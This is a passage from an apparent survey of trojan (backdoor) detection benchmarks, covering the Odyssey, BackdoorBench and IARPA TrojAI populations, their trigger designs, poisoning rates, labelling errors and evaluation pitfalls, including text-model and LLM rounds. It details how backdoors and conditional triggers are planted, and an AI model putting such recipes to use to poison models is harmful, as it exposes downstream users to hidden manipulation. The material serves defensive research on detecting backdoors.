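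The difference in training shows up in ordinary accuracy. For the smallest of the three architectures, Zhang and colleagues' clean networks averaged 98.8%, while the trojaned ones averaged between 96.5% and 97.6%, depending on the trigger and the attack. This gap may have helped their detector, which searches for a single faint pattern that makes a network misclassify at least 80% of pictures when added to them, then trains a classifier on the pattern and its energy. A network that classifies digits less confidently should be easier to fool, whatever the reason for its lower confidence.

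The gap probably matters less in the other population. The trojaned networks of Sikka and colleagues have a mean clean accuracy of 97.4% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, which suggests that a few networks have very low accuracy. For example, a dozen at 60% and the rest at 98.5% would produce almost exactly those figures. The acceptance rule, as described, used only triggered data, so it could have admitted such networks. Low clean accuracy would then expose those dozen as trojaned but would not help detect the other 393.

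Cassandra correctly classified 94.4% of the test networks in Zhang and colleagues' population. Its accuracy was still 90% to 92% when the training and test networks had different triggers, though, as with ULP, all the networks came from the same recipes.

Sikka and colleagues compared several detectors on their 810 networks, using random splits. Their own detector looks for neurons in the next-to-last layer that push clean images towards a class other than the predicted one, then amplifies those neurons and measures how fast accuracy falls. Its best version had a ROC-AUC of 0.96, and their reimplementation of Cassandra had 0.97.

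ULP scored 0.54 here, down from 1.00 on its authors' MNIST networks, even though the digits were the same and the team retrained ULP on the new population. The new networks had three architectures instead of one and were trained with much less poisoned data. Either difference could explain the drop.

Neural Cleanse had a ROC-AUC of 0.70, which helps to interpret the earlier 18%. Sikka and colleagues gave each network a score of 1 if Neural Cleanse raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, so a ROC-AUC of 0.70 means the alarm rate was 40 percentage points higher for trojaned networks than for clean ones. The method therefore responds to something in trojaned digit networks, and it flagged at least 40% of them here. It may have done worse on the networks of Karra and colleagues because their trojans affected only the digit 4, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that sends pictures of any class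 to the target.

### The Odyssey networks

*Odyssey* has over 1,000 networks for each of three image sets: MNIST, CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale images of clothing. About half of the networks are clean. The CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST networks use four architectures (DenseNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and ResNet18), and the MNIST networks use four small custom ones. Rahnavard, Mian and Shah state on the collection's download page that every image set has both clean and trojaned networks in all four of its architectures.

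There are 47 patch triggers and four colour filters. The patches mostly cover 1% to 3% of the picture and can appear anywhere in it. The trojans also differ in which wrong answers they produce. A many-to-one trojan sends every class to one target, a many-to-many trojan gives each class its own target, and a mixed trojan combines the two and leaves some classes unaffected. Earlier public collections had only many-to-one trojans and narrower versions of them.

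The effect of patch size depends on the trojan's mapping. Larger patches made many-to-one trojans more reliable and the other kinds less so. In a many-to-many trojan, the network still has to recognise the object to pick the intended wrong class, and a large patch covers part of the object.

The team took several steps that reduce the risk of pipeline artifacts. They trained every network from scratch "to avoid dataset bias". Triggered pictures replaced clean ones, so the training sets for clean and trojaned networks were the same size. The poisoned share was 15% to 20%, because higher shares lowered clean accuracy too much. A trojaned network also had to come within about two points of a clean network's accuracy. The team did not build matched clean models, so here too the patches and wrong labels appear only in the trojaned networks' training data.

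The clean and trojaned networks may also differ in whether they were trained with noise. The 2020 version of *Odyssey* mentions background noise in the input images as a regulariser for the trojaned networks, which makes them less sensitive to small details. If the clean networks were trained without noise, the noise would be a pipeline artifact. The 2021 version omits this sentence. Both versions test detectors on a separate set of noise-trained networks as an unfamiliar case, which suggests that most of the main collection was trained without noise.

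### How trojans move the decision boundary

A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one for each class, and the decision boundary runs between them. The *Odyssey* team wanted to know how a trojan changes it. For a linear two-class network with output $M(\mathbf x)=\mathbf w^\top\mathbf x+b$, the shortest move from a picture $\mathbf x$ to the boundary is

$$T_{\mathbf x}=-\frac{M(\mathbf x)}{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert_2}\,\frac{\mathbf w}{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert_2}.$$

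A real network has a curved boundary, so the team used an existing method, DeepFool. It treats the boundary as flat near the picture, moves the picture to it and repeats this until the predicted class changes. The average length of the total move over many clean pictures is the network's margin:

| Image set | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
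| CIFAR10 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Many-to-one trojans shrink the margin on all three image sets, though by only 3% on CIFAR10. Many-to-many trojans shrink it on MNIST and enlarge it on the other two, so a small margin is not a general sign of a trojan.

The directions of the moves were more consistent. The team scaled each move to length 1, put the moves in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the moves line up. If the moves were all parallel, only one singular value would be nonzero. For every kind of mapping, the values fell faster after the first few in trojaned CIFAR10 networks than in clean ones. The team concludes that inserting a trojan creates a dominant direction in which a short move can take many different pictures across the boundary.

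This fits the idea of a trojan as a shortcut to the target class. But the comparison is between networks trained on clean pictures and networks trained on data that was 15% to 20% triggered and mislabelled. The team thinks many-to-many trojans produce larger margins because the triggered pictures act as hard examples, which push the classes further apart. Other hard examples might do the same. Training networks on patched pictures with correct labels would show how much of the change comes from the trojan.

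The team's detector uses the dominant direction. It takes 40 clean images per class, adds up the directions to the nearest boundary and scales the sum to a fixed length $\xi$. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, stopping once the pattern makes the network misclassify more than half of these images. Then it adds the pattern to the remaining clean images, and if the network misclassifies at least half of them, the detector classifies it as trojaned.

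The detector needs no training on labelled networks, but someone has to choose $\xi$. It classified 98.7% of the CIFAR10 networks correctly with $\xi=10$, but only 76.1% with 7.5 and 69.4% with 12.5. The right length $\xi$ depends on how far ordinary pictures lie from the decision boundary, and training can change that distance with or without a trojan. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the team set $\xi$ to 5, accuracy was 86.4% and 85.3%. The final error threshold matters less, since accuracy was at least 95% for any value from 0.4 to 0.6. The team's claim that the detector is not hypersensitive to its settings therefore holds for this threshold but not for $\xi$.

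### New triggers and new ways of training

The team also tested the detector on networks unlike those in the main experiment, with MNTD and ULP for comparison. The figures are the percentage of networks classified correctly:

| Test networks | *Odyssey* detector | MNTD | ULP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main CIFAR10 collection | 98.7 | 92.5 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR10, colour filters as triggers | 96.9 | 61.4 | 62.9 |
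| CIFAR10, trained with noise | 84.6 | 71.9 | 60.9 |
| Adversarially trained networks from TrojAI round 3 | 61.1 | 46.6 | 53.4 |

The *Odyssey* detector lost 2 points when the triggers were new filters and 14 when the networks were trained with noise. The filter test is small, with 12 trojaned networks per mapping, but the noise test has 160 clean and trojaned networks. Changing how the networks were trained therefore hurt this detector more than changing the trigger, a weakness that tests on held-out triggers miss. MNTD lost more on the filters (31 points) than on the noise (21 points).

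The team suspects that noise changes the boundary so that a real trojan no longer creates a dominant direction. It also suspects that adversarial training, in which a network is trained on pictures altered to make it misclassify them, has the same effect. The drop with noise therefore does not prove that the detector had been picking up an artifact. On the round-3 networks, the detector also had only five pictures per class. Whatever the cause, the 98.7% applies to networks trained in the ordinary way.

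### Many attacks or many networks

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a later collection, *BackdoorBench*, for a different purpose. It implements 16 ways of inserting trojans, far more than *Odyssey* contains, and 27 defences. They ran 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences, using five proportions of poisoned data, four architectures and four image sets, for a total of 11,492 evaluations. Users can download the network for a chosen combination.

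Most of these defences try to repair a network or clean its data, and the scores reflect that. One of them, the defence effectiveness rating, is

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big(\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ACC}})+1\big),$$

where the two differences are the drops in attack success rate and clean accuracy after the defence. A defence that cuts the ASR from 95% to 5% and costs two points of accuracy scores 0.94. With the attacks side by side, Wu and colleagues could see that most defences dealt easily with the attack from *BadNets*, while an attack that blends a faint image into the whole picture survived most of them.

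*BackdoorBench* is less suited to estimating a detector's error rate because it covers only 16 combinations of architecture and image set. With one clean network per combination, an estimated false-positive rate of 10% would have a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for the roughly 1,700 clean networks in *Odyssey*.

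## The TrojAI image rounds

The MNTD and ULP detectors were tested on networks their own developers had made. In IARPA's TrojAI programme, one group made the networks and other groups built the detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory were the main evaluators. IARPA also lists the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories as evaluation partners. It names ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as the lead contractors for detectors. Outside teams could also compete.

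IARPA announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of networks and the removal of trojans. Its 19,264 networks, about half of them trojaned, are more than five times as many as those in *Odyssey*. Reese and colleagues list more than half of the 28,235 leftover networks under a single text round.

Each round had its own population, and the evaluators tried to make the rounds progressively harder. Seven detection rounds used images, with 7,397 networks in total:

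| Round | Date | Task | Training | Test | Holdout | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2020 | traffic signs | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 2 | August 2020 | traffic signs | 1,104 | 144 | 144 | – |
| 3 | December 2020 | traffic signs | 1,008 | 288 | 288 | 867 |
| 4 | February 2021 | traffic signs | 1,007 | 288 | 288 | 1,835 |
| 10 | August 2022 | object detection | 144 | 144 | 144 | – |
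| 11 | September 2022 | traffic signs | 288 | 216 | 216 | – |
| 13 | February 2023 | object detection | 121 | 185 | 180 | 1,119 |

The counts come from the programme's final report. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* gives slightly higher figures for round 13: 128, 192 and 192.

### How the evaluators made the networks

Each picture in the traffic-sign rounds combines an invented sign with a road scene. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* documents round 1, where making a trojaned network went roughly like this:

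1. Pick five signs from a pool of 600. These are the classes.
2. Draw a trigger, which is a polygon with 3 to 12 sides in one random colour. It covers about 6% or about 20% of the sign.
3. Paste the polygon onto signs of other classes and label those pictures as the target class, until they make up about 10% or about 50% of it.
4. Tilt each sign to imitate a viewing angle and paste it into a road scene.
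5. Vary the pictures with noise, mirror images, rotations of up to 30 degrees, and zooms and shifts of up to 10%. Crop each to 224×224 pixels.
6. Train one of three architectures (ResNet50, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121) to an accuracy above 99%.

A clean network skips steps 2 and 3. Only the trojaned networks trained on patched pictures and wrong labels, as in the digit populations of Zhang and colleagues and Sikka and colleagues.

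With composite pictures, evaluators can set the size, colour and position of every trigger and make as many pictures as they need. But the invented signs are probably easier to tell apart than most things in real photographs, so networks trained on these pictures do a simple job almost perfectly. A detector that works on them may not work as well on a mediocre network trained on messy data.

Round 2 varied much more. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists over 20 architectures, from small ones meant for phones to 152-layer ResNets, and between 5 and 25 classes per network. The poisoned share of the target class ranged from 1% to 50%. The weather in the images also varied at random, including the strength of rain and fog.

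The round added a second kind of trigger, a set of five "Instagram" filters that change the colours of the whole picture, for example by giving it a sepia tone. Many trigger-inversion methods look for a compact patch, which these filters don't contain.

A metadata file records each network's settings, including its architecture, trigger and source of backgrounds. Users can therefore check whether an architecture is more common among the trojaned networks, or compute a detector's ROC-AUC separately for each architecture.

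### What a trigger does, and when

The simplest TrojAI trigger has a one-to-one mapping, which makes the network classify signs of one source class as one target class. A network can have several such triggers, so one might turn class 2 into class 3 while another turns class 5 into class 1. In a one-to-two mapping, two triggers act on the same source class, so a red polygon might turn class 2 into class 3 and a blue one might turn it into class 4. A global trigger sends signs of every class to one target. The evaluators put up to four triggers in a single network. They could have used more, but each extra trigger risked causing ordinary errors.

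A trigger can also come with conditions:

- With a class condition, it works only on signs of the source class.
- With a spatial condition, it works only in a certain part of the picture, such as the bottom left of the sign.
- With a spectral condition, it works only in the right colour. For filters, this means that only the right filter has an effect.

Round 11 added a texture condition, under which the polygon also needs the right surface pattern.

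These conditions make trigger inversion harder. A search that pastes patches on pictures of every class will find a global trigger, but a one-to-one trigger may change the network's classification of only a small fraction of those pictures. Checking each pair of source and target classes separately soon takes too long, because the number of pairs grows from 20 with the five classes of round 1 to 600 with 25 classes. According to NIST's *image-classification-sep2022*, some round-11 networks had about 130 classes, or 16,770 pairs. The test server allowed 15 minutes per network, or about 0.05 seconds per pair, so a detector had to narrow down the pairs before running a full search.

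### Spurious triggers

Poisoned images alone do not guarantee that a network learns the intended condition. Gu and colleagues put yellow squares only on stop signs, so their training data contained no warning signs with yellow squares. The network could have learned that a yellow square means "speed limit" on any sign. This would cause labelling errors in a population with class conditions, because the metadata would record a one-to-one trojan when the network contained something closer to a global one.

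The evaluators therefore used spurious triggers, which appear in training where they should have no effect. To train a network to classify class 2 signs with a red polygon as class 3, they also put the polygon on signs of other classes and left those labels correct. The network then has to use both the polygon and the sign to classify the training images correctly. For a spatial condition, the spurious trigger is in the wrong place, and for a spectral condition it has the wrong colour.

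Precise triggers make an attack better because they are less likely to be revealed by accident. They also make detection harder, because an approximate copy of the trigger may have no effect.

In round 11, the evaluators used many more spurious triggers and also put them in the training data of clean networks. This weakens one possible pipeline artifact, because having learned to process polygons is no longer a sign that a network is trojaned.

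Such a clean network comes close to a matched clean model. A full match would also need as many patched pictures as its trojaned counterpart and the same training schedule, and NIST does not confirm this in its description of the round. Wrong labels also remain a difference between the groups, because this kind of attack depends on them.

### Object detection

An object detector (a network that finds objects, unrelated to a trojan detector) draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. This gives an attacker more options than a classifier does. TrojAI's two object-detection rounds had four kinds of trojan:

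| Trojan | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Misclassification | A box gets the wrong label |
| Evasion | A box disappears |
| Localisation | A box moves up, down, left or right by its own size |
| Injection | A new box appears around the trigger |

A trigger's effect can be local or global. A local trigger affects only the object it sits on. In one example from Reese and colleagues, a network misses the one zebra with a patch on it but still finds the rest of the herd. A global trigger affects every object of the source class and can sit in the background.

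Round 10 used COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Round 13 used composite street scenes and real aerial photographs. The real photographs allow triggers that look like part of the scene. In one aerial photograph, the trigger sits in the middle of a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art. The images shown to clean networks in round 13 again included spurious triggers.

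Round 13 also has a gap in its design. NIST made no DETR networks for the aerial photographs because DETR, one of the round's three architectures, was unstable in training. Both clean and trojaned networks are missing, so the gap does not help a detector tell them apart. If only the trojaned DETR networks had failed, every DETR network on aerial photographs would have been clean, and a detector could have used that pattern.

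The evaluators built these rounds from published, already trained networks, and the early traffic-sign rounds from random weights.

### Testing on networks nobody else has

The evaluators split each population into three sets. They published the training set with labels so that teams could develop their detectors on it. They kept the test set on a NIST server and used it for the public leaderboard. They also kept a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set.

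To enter, a team packs its detector and all the software it needs into a single file, called a container, and shares the file with NIST. The server runs the detector on each test network inside a virtual machine with no internet access, then posts the scores. According to Reese and colleagues, teams don't receive the test networks because people could then solve the cases by hand or learn about the trojans by looking at inputs and outputs. The programme wanted detectors that don't depend on either.

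On the server, NIST also leaves out files that would reveal whether a network is trojaned. From round 3, the published trojaned networks have a folder of triggered example pictures, which the clean networks lack, so a detector could get a perfect score by checking whether the folder exists.

Sequestering the test set does not fully prevent teams from tuning their detectors to it. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, and a team that keeps whatever changes raise its score will gradually fit its detector to the particular networks in the set. The holdout set is meant to reveal this overfitting, and round 1 is an example.

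The main score at the time was cross-entropy. If a detector gives network $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being trojaned, and $y_i$ is the true label, the score over $n$ networks is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big],$$

and lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores $\ln 2\approx0.693$. The target for round 1 was 0.3465, half of that. Five containers from four teams reached it on the test set, and NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives their results on the 100 holdout networks:

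| Team | Cross-entropy | 95% interval | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch | 0.225 | ±0.098 | 0.97 |
| IceTorch, later version | 0.233 | ±0.083 | 0.97 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | ±0.117 | 0.92 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | ±0.123 | 0.89 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | ±0.127 | 0.89 |

Two of the four teams missed the target on the holdout set. NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set, because several had beaten the target again. This conclusion seems fair for IceTorch and Perspecta, but the evidence is unclear for the other two teams. The containers were chosen because they did well on the test set, so some drop is normal, and both teams' intervals include the target.

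Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss for a clean network is 2.3 if a detector gives it a 0.9 probability of being trojaned, 4.6 at 0.99, and infinite at 1.0. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main score, which made this unnecessary.

The programme also shrank the training sets, from 1,104 networks in round 2 to 121 in round 13, to encourage detectors that need few labelled examples. A meta-classifier is less likely to learn a weak artifact from the smaller set, though it could still easily learn a strong one.

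Testing does not reveal an artifact that the training and test networks share. NIST describes the test networks of rounds 2, 3 and 11 as drawn from an "identical generating distribution" to the training networks. In *Results*, NIST warns that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset in question and does not indicate a detector's general quality.

### Ordinary errors that look like trojans

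A label in a reference population records how a network was trained, and a detector has to infer the label from the trained network. A network's behavior may not match its label if the network is clean but behaves as though it had a trojan.

The simplest case is a badly trained network that keeps making the same mistake. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout the programme, and that many came from ordinary misclassification.

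The evaluators responded by requiring every network in rounds 1 to 3, clean or trojaned, to classify more than 99% of ordinary pictures correctly. This also limits how much a detector can gain from a difference in accuracy like the one in Zhang and colleagues' population, because any two networks' accuracies then differ by less than 1 percentage point.

A threshold on overall accuracy gets weaker as the number of classes grows. Suppose all classes are equally common and all of a network's errors fall on one class. At 99% overall accuracy, the network misclassifies 5% of that class if there are 5 classes and 25% if there are 25. With 130 classes, it could misclassify every picture of the class and still be 99.2% accurate overall. Checking accuracy class by class would catch such failures. Karra and colleagues' framework already measures accuracy on clean examples of the attacked classes. A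 clean network has no attacked classes, so the builder would have to check every class.

Even with the thresholds, detector teams had to write filters to remove false positives.

### Natural trojans and adversarial training

An accurate network can still have a natural trojan. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to associate cows with grass because most pictures of cows contain grass. The network might then report a cow in a picture that has grass but no cow. An attacker could use the grass in much the same way as a planted trigger, even though nobody poisoned the training data.

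Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to make a network misclassify them, cause a similar problem. Some alterations work on many different images and are hard to tell from triggers. Trigger inversion is especially prone to this problem because it finds such alterations whether or not anyone trained the network to respond to them.

*EX-RAY* (2021), which introduced a method for telling natural trojans from planted ones, reports that most teams struggled with round 2 because natural triggers were so common. IARPA responded in round 3 by using adversarial training to push the classes further apart, so that small changes to an image would no longer move it into another class.

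NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* describes two versions. One is projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters a training picture $\mathbf x$ in $T$ small steps:

$$\mathbf x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\mathbf x_t+\frac{2\epsilon}{T}\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_{\mathbf x}L(\mathbf x_t,y)\Big).$$

$L$ is the network's loss on the picture, and $y$ is now the picture's correct class. Each step moves every pixel in the direction that increases the loss. $\Pi_\epsilon$ then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. With $\epsilon=8/255$ and $T=4$, each step changes a pixel by 4 of the 255 brightness levels. A pixel that moves the same way each time reaches its limit after two steps, which leaves two steps for corrections. The other version, "Fast is Better than Free", takes a single step of $1.2\,\epsilon$ and needs much less computation.

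For adversarial training, NIST used limits of 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels, altered 10% or 30% of the training batches, and ran PGD for 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. The metadata file records these settings for each network, which matters because adversarial training changes the weights and would create a pipeline artifact if clean and trojaned networks received different amounts.

Adversarial training only indirectly addresses natural patch triggers, because it makes networks resist faint changes spread over the whole picture, whereas a polygon changes a few pixels by a lot. A network could be robust to every change of up to 16 brightness levels and still misclassify images that contain a bright red triangle. Reese and colleagues say that the evaluators made their networks as robust as was reasonable, but that the confusion with adversarial examples still affected the programme.

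Adversarial training also makes the population less typical, since many networks in ordinary use have had none. A detector that fails on round 3 might do well on ordinary networks, or the reverse. The *Odyssey* detector did far worse on the round-3 networks than on its own collection.

*EX-RAY* helps a detector by checking whether a candidate trigger found by another method merely imitates the target class. Suppose a patch makes a network classify sign A as sign B. The method first looks for a small set of internal features that separate ordinary pictures of A from ordinary pictures of B. Swapping the values of these features must make the network classify A as B and B as A. The method then finds the features that separate plain pictures of A from pictures of A with the patch. If the two sets are similar, the patch works by adding B's normal features, perhaps because it looks like the arrow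 on sign B, and the method treats it as natural. If they differ, the patch works through other features, which suggests that someone planted the trigger.

The method needs no training on labelled networks, so *EX-RAY* could use both the training and test networks of rounds 2 to 4 for evaluation. The method also can't learn the evaluators' recipe the way a meta-classifier can. But it assumes that a planted trigger uses different features from the target class. An attacker could choose a trigger that resembles the target, and the trojan would then look natural.

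Whether flagging a natural trojan should count as a false positive depends on the detector's purpose. TrojAI labels networks by whether someone poisoned them, so a detector loses points for flagging a clean network with a natural trojan. This suits someone trying to find out whether a supplier is dishonest. Someone deciding whether to use the network might want the warning anyway, because the weakness is real and an attacker can exploit it, but a single yes-or-no label cannot serve both purposes.

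### Four trojaned networks with no trigger

NIST told the TrojAI mailing list that, because of a bug in the code for adding triggers, four round-1 networks were labeled "poisoned" even though their training images contained no triggers. According to the notice, two were in the training set and two in the test set, and the holdout set was unaffected. The round's web page instead lists all four ID numbers under the training data and two other numbers under the test data. These two may be the same test networks with new numbers, but the page doesn't explain the difference. NIST advised people not to use the affected networks.

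Two wrong labels hardly matter among 1,000 training networks, but the test set had only 100. Suppose a perfect detector ranks the 48 real trojans above all 50 clean networks and treats the two mislabelled ones as clean. On average, each of those two outranks half the clean networks. The detector's ROC-AUC is then

$$\frac{48\times50+2\times25}{50\times50}=0.98.$$

The effect on cross-entropy is larger. If the detector correctly gives the two networks a probability of 0.01, each has a loss of 4.6. Averaged over 100 networks, these losses add 0.092 to the detector's score, more than a quarter of the maximum allowed, 0.3465.

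The mistake also produced something close to a control group. If the bug's only effect was to leave out the triggers, the four networks went through the same process as the trojaned group without acquiring a trojan. A detector should classify them as clean if it responds to trojans, but as trojaned if it responds to the process. Four networks are too few to support a conclusion, and any wrong labels in their training data would complicate the comparison, but a builder could deliberately make a few hundred of them.

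### The effect of acceptance rules

The last difference between the groups comes from deciding which networks to keep. The catalogue entry for the rejected networks, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), says that some failed to meet criteria that included accuracy and attack success rate. It says the networks "should not be considered high quality" and advises users to check the metadata before using them.

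An ASR threshold is sensible because a network that doesn't respond to its trigger is mislabeled as trojaned, and an attacker would discard it. But clean networks don't have to pass a comparable test.

This can create an artifact even if the evaluators balance every setting before training. Suppose they train 500 trojaned networks with weak adversarial training and 500 with strong, and do the same for clean networks. If 90% of the trojaned networks with weak adversarial training pass the ASR test (450 networks) but only 60% of those with strong adversarial training do (300 networks), then 60% of the remaining trojaned networks had weak adversarial training, compared with 50% of the clean ones. A detector that recognises only the strength of adversarial training would have a ROC-AUC of 0.55. That is a small advantage, but architecture, number of classes and training length could each add a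 little more, and a meta-classifier can combine them.

These pass rates are invented, and the published totals don't separate leftovers that failed a test from those that were surplus. But there were enough leftovers that selection could have been strong. Round 4 had 1,835 leftovers, more than the 1,583 networks the evaluators used, and round 13 had more than twice as many leftovers as networks in use.

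The builder can fix this by balancing after the acceptance tests. The builder counts the trojaned networks that passed for each combination of architecture, number of classes and training settings, then picks clean networks in the same proportions. This requires a surplus of clean networks, so training more networks than a round needs can help if the builder uses the extras for matching.

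## The TrojAI text, agent, malware and language-model rounds

Image triggers are easy to make in bulk because a picture with a polygon on it is still a valid picture. But a random change to a PDF file may make it impossible to open, and an agent that learns by playing a game has no labelled training set to poison. The TrojAI evaluators faced these problems from early 2021, when they moved on to text and later to agents, malware and large language models. Their detection rounds outside images contain 11,533 networks, more than the image rounds. The totals below are sums of the counts in Reese and colleagues.

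| Kind of network | Detection rounds | Networks | How the trojan usually went in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification and question answering | 6 | 6,882 | Wrong answers on texts that contain a trigger |
| Agents | 4 | 1,912 | A changed reward once the trigger appears |
| Malware and network security | 6 | 2,568 | Trigger features in harmless files, with correct labels |
| Large language models | 2 | 171 | Fine-tuning on triggers paired with the attacker's responses |

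### Words and phrases

The first text round, round 5, used networks that classify film and product reviews as positive or negative. NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021* describes the design, in which a published language model (BERT, GPT-2 or DistilBERT) turned each review into a list of numbers (768 for BERT) and a small recurrent network classified the list. The evaluators trained only the recurrent network, so the whole trojan had to be in that part.

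A trigger was a character such as "^", a word such as "cromulent", or a phrase such as "I watched an 8D movie." The evaluators inserted it into 5%, 10% or 20% of the reviews in one class and switched the labels of those reviews. Some triggers worked only in the first or second half of a review, or only in reviews of one class, and some networks had two separate triggers.

A word used as a trigger could change the output of a clean network through its ordinary meaning, as when "terrible" is added to a favourable film review. Coloured polygons mostly avoid this problem. NIST therefore tested every trigger on 100 clean networks by comparing their output for each review with and without it. Only triggers that were neutral in context were suitable. This check makes it unlikely that a trigger's effect in a trojaned network comes from its ordinary meaning.

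A trigger's wording also affects how well an attack stays hidden. Reese and colleagues found that odd combinations of words make specific triggers, but a reader is likely to notice them. A common phrase attracts less attention, but an innocent user may type it and set off the trojan.

NIST accepted networks with a clean accuracy as low as 80%, compared with 99% in the first three image rounds, but required the trigger to work at least 95% of the time. A clean network could therefore misclassify one review in five. Many reviews would then lie near the boundary between positive and negative, where an ordinary word might change the result, and a search for triggers may find many such words.

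Adversarial training also had to change, because words can't be altered by small amounts. The evaluators instead altered the embeddings that the language model produced. NIST notes that it is unclear what such a change means for the text, and treats the method as a way to add variety to the training data. NIST trained some networks without it because it did not know how adversarial training would affect detectors.

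Later rounds also used named-entity recognition and extractive question answering. In named-entity recognition, a network labels each word of a text, for example as part of the name of a person or place, so an attack can change the label on one name without changing the others. In extractive question answering, the network selects the part of a text that answers a question, and an attack can make it select the wrong part. Round 9 mixed both tasks with sentiment classification, according to NIST.

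The mixture of tasks was awkward for detectors that examine outputs, because a sentiment network gives one result per review and an entity network gives one per word. SRI International's TABDet summarised the final-layer outputs in a common format, so that one classifier could learn from networks for all three tasks.

Trigger inversion also had to change, because it usually adjusts an input in tiny steps, and one word can't be gradually turned into another. PICCOLO, from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, replaces an unknown word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary, so the search can adjust those probabilities gradually. The search rarely recovers a long trigger exactly, so PICCOLO tests whether the network is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words. It took first place in rounds 6 and 7.

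### Clean networks with triggers

Round 5 was the largest TrojAI round, and it had a serious labelling error. NIST found that a mistake during packaging had contaminated some networks, so that nominally clean ones contained a trigger. The errata list them by number for the training, test and holdout sets:

| Set | Networks | Contaminated | Share of the nominally clean half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,656 | 158 | 19% |
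| Test | 504 | 47 | 19% |
| Holdout | 504 | 38 | 15% |

The round-1 bug had left four networks labelled as trojaned without a trigger. This error went the other way and affected 243 networks.

It puts a ceiling on honest scores. Suppose a perfect trojan detector treats the 47 contaminated test networks exactly like the 252 labelled as trojaned. It ranks every labelled trojan above the 205 truly clean networks and does no better than a coin toss against the other 47. Its ROC-AUC is then

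$$\frac{205+0.5\times47}{252}=0.91.$$

Reese and colleagues list scores of 0.94 and 0.95 for two teams in this round. NIST may have removed or relabelled the contaminated networks before computing the scores. If it did not, the detectors could not have scored this high by finding trojans alone. They would also have needed to tell deliberate trojans from accidental ones, for example by a difference in strength or in training.

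In the training set, the error could have led a meta-classifier to learn a pipeline artifact instead of the trojan. With 158 trojaned networks labelled as clean, having a trojan no longer predicts the label perfectly. If the pipeline left a trace in all the deliberately trojaned networks and no others, that trace would predict the label better, so training would favour it.

NIST advises against using the listed networks and suggests replacing round 5 entirely with round 6, whose networks are similar. That is safe, but it leaves far less data for training a detector, because round 6 has only 48 training networks. Dropping the 158 contaminated networks from round 5 would leave 1,498, provided the list is complete.

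### Agents that learn to enter lava

A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data by observing its surroundings, acting and receiving rewards, and it gradually learns which actions lead to rewards. The evaluators inserted trojans by changing what the agent observed, what it was rewarded for, or both.

The first agent round used LavaWorld, a small grid crossed by a line of lava with a single safe gap. The agent starts in the top-left corner and must reach a green goal in the bottom-right. It receives only the 7×7 block of squares in front of it, encoded as integers. If it reaches the goal at step $t$ of at most $T$, its reward is $1-0.9\,t/T$, so arriving at step 20 with a limit of 100 gives 0.82. Entering the lava ends the game with a reward of zero.

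With a trigger present, the lava pays instead of the goal. In Reese and colleagues' description, the reward for the trojaned agent is

$$\bar R=\begin{cases}1-0.9\,t/T & \text{at the goal, without the trigger}\\[2pt] 1-0.9\,t/T & \text{in the lava, with the trigger}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(The formula they print beside the description is different. It would pay a triggered agent for reaching the goal, and more the later it arrived, so it is probably a slip.)

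The trigger multiplied every number in the observation by $a$ and added $b$. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, for instance, a square coded 3 would become 7. Training alternated between ordinary and triggered games, and the evaluators found that the best mixture of the two differed for each combination of trigger, behaviour and environment.

Such a trigger is unrealistic, because an attacker would have to tamper with the signal between the agent's sensors and its network. It may also introduce an artifact, because if the clean agents train only in the ordinary environment, only the trojaned agents receive altered observations during training. A detector could respond to that difference in training, regardless of what the agent had learned to do about the lava.

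The evaluators moved to triggers that can occur naturally. In Randomized LavaWorld, lava squares appear at random but always leave a safe path, and the trigger is a cross of five lava squares. Crosses occur by chance, though rarely, so the evaluators could insert a trojan by changing only the reward. From the moment a cross came into view until the game ended, the agent earned a reward for entering one of the cross's squares. To make training practical, the evaluators could also generate games in which the agent was certain to see a cross.

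Natural triggers make clean and trojaned agents more comparable, because both can encounter the same patterns. The agents are still not matched if only the trojaned ones play the games in which a cross is guaranteed to appear. A matched clean agent would also play those games, but with the ordinary reward.

Two later environments made the triggers harder to identify. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object in one room and has to choose the corridor that leads to the same object. The walls have random colours, and a particular pattern of colours is the trigger, which reverses the reward. The agent can no longer see the pattern when it chooses, so it has to remember both the object and the trigger. The evaluators therefore used recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

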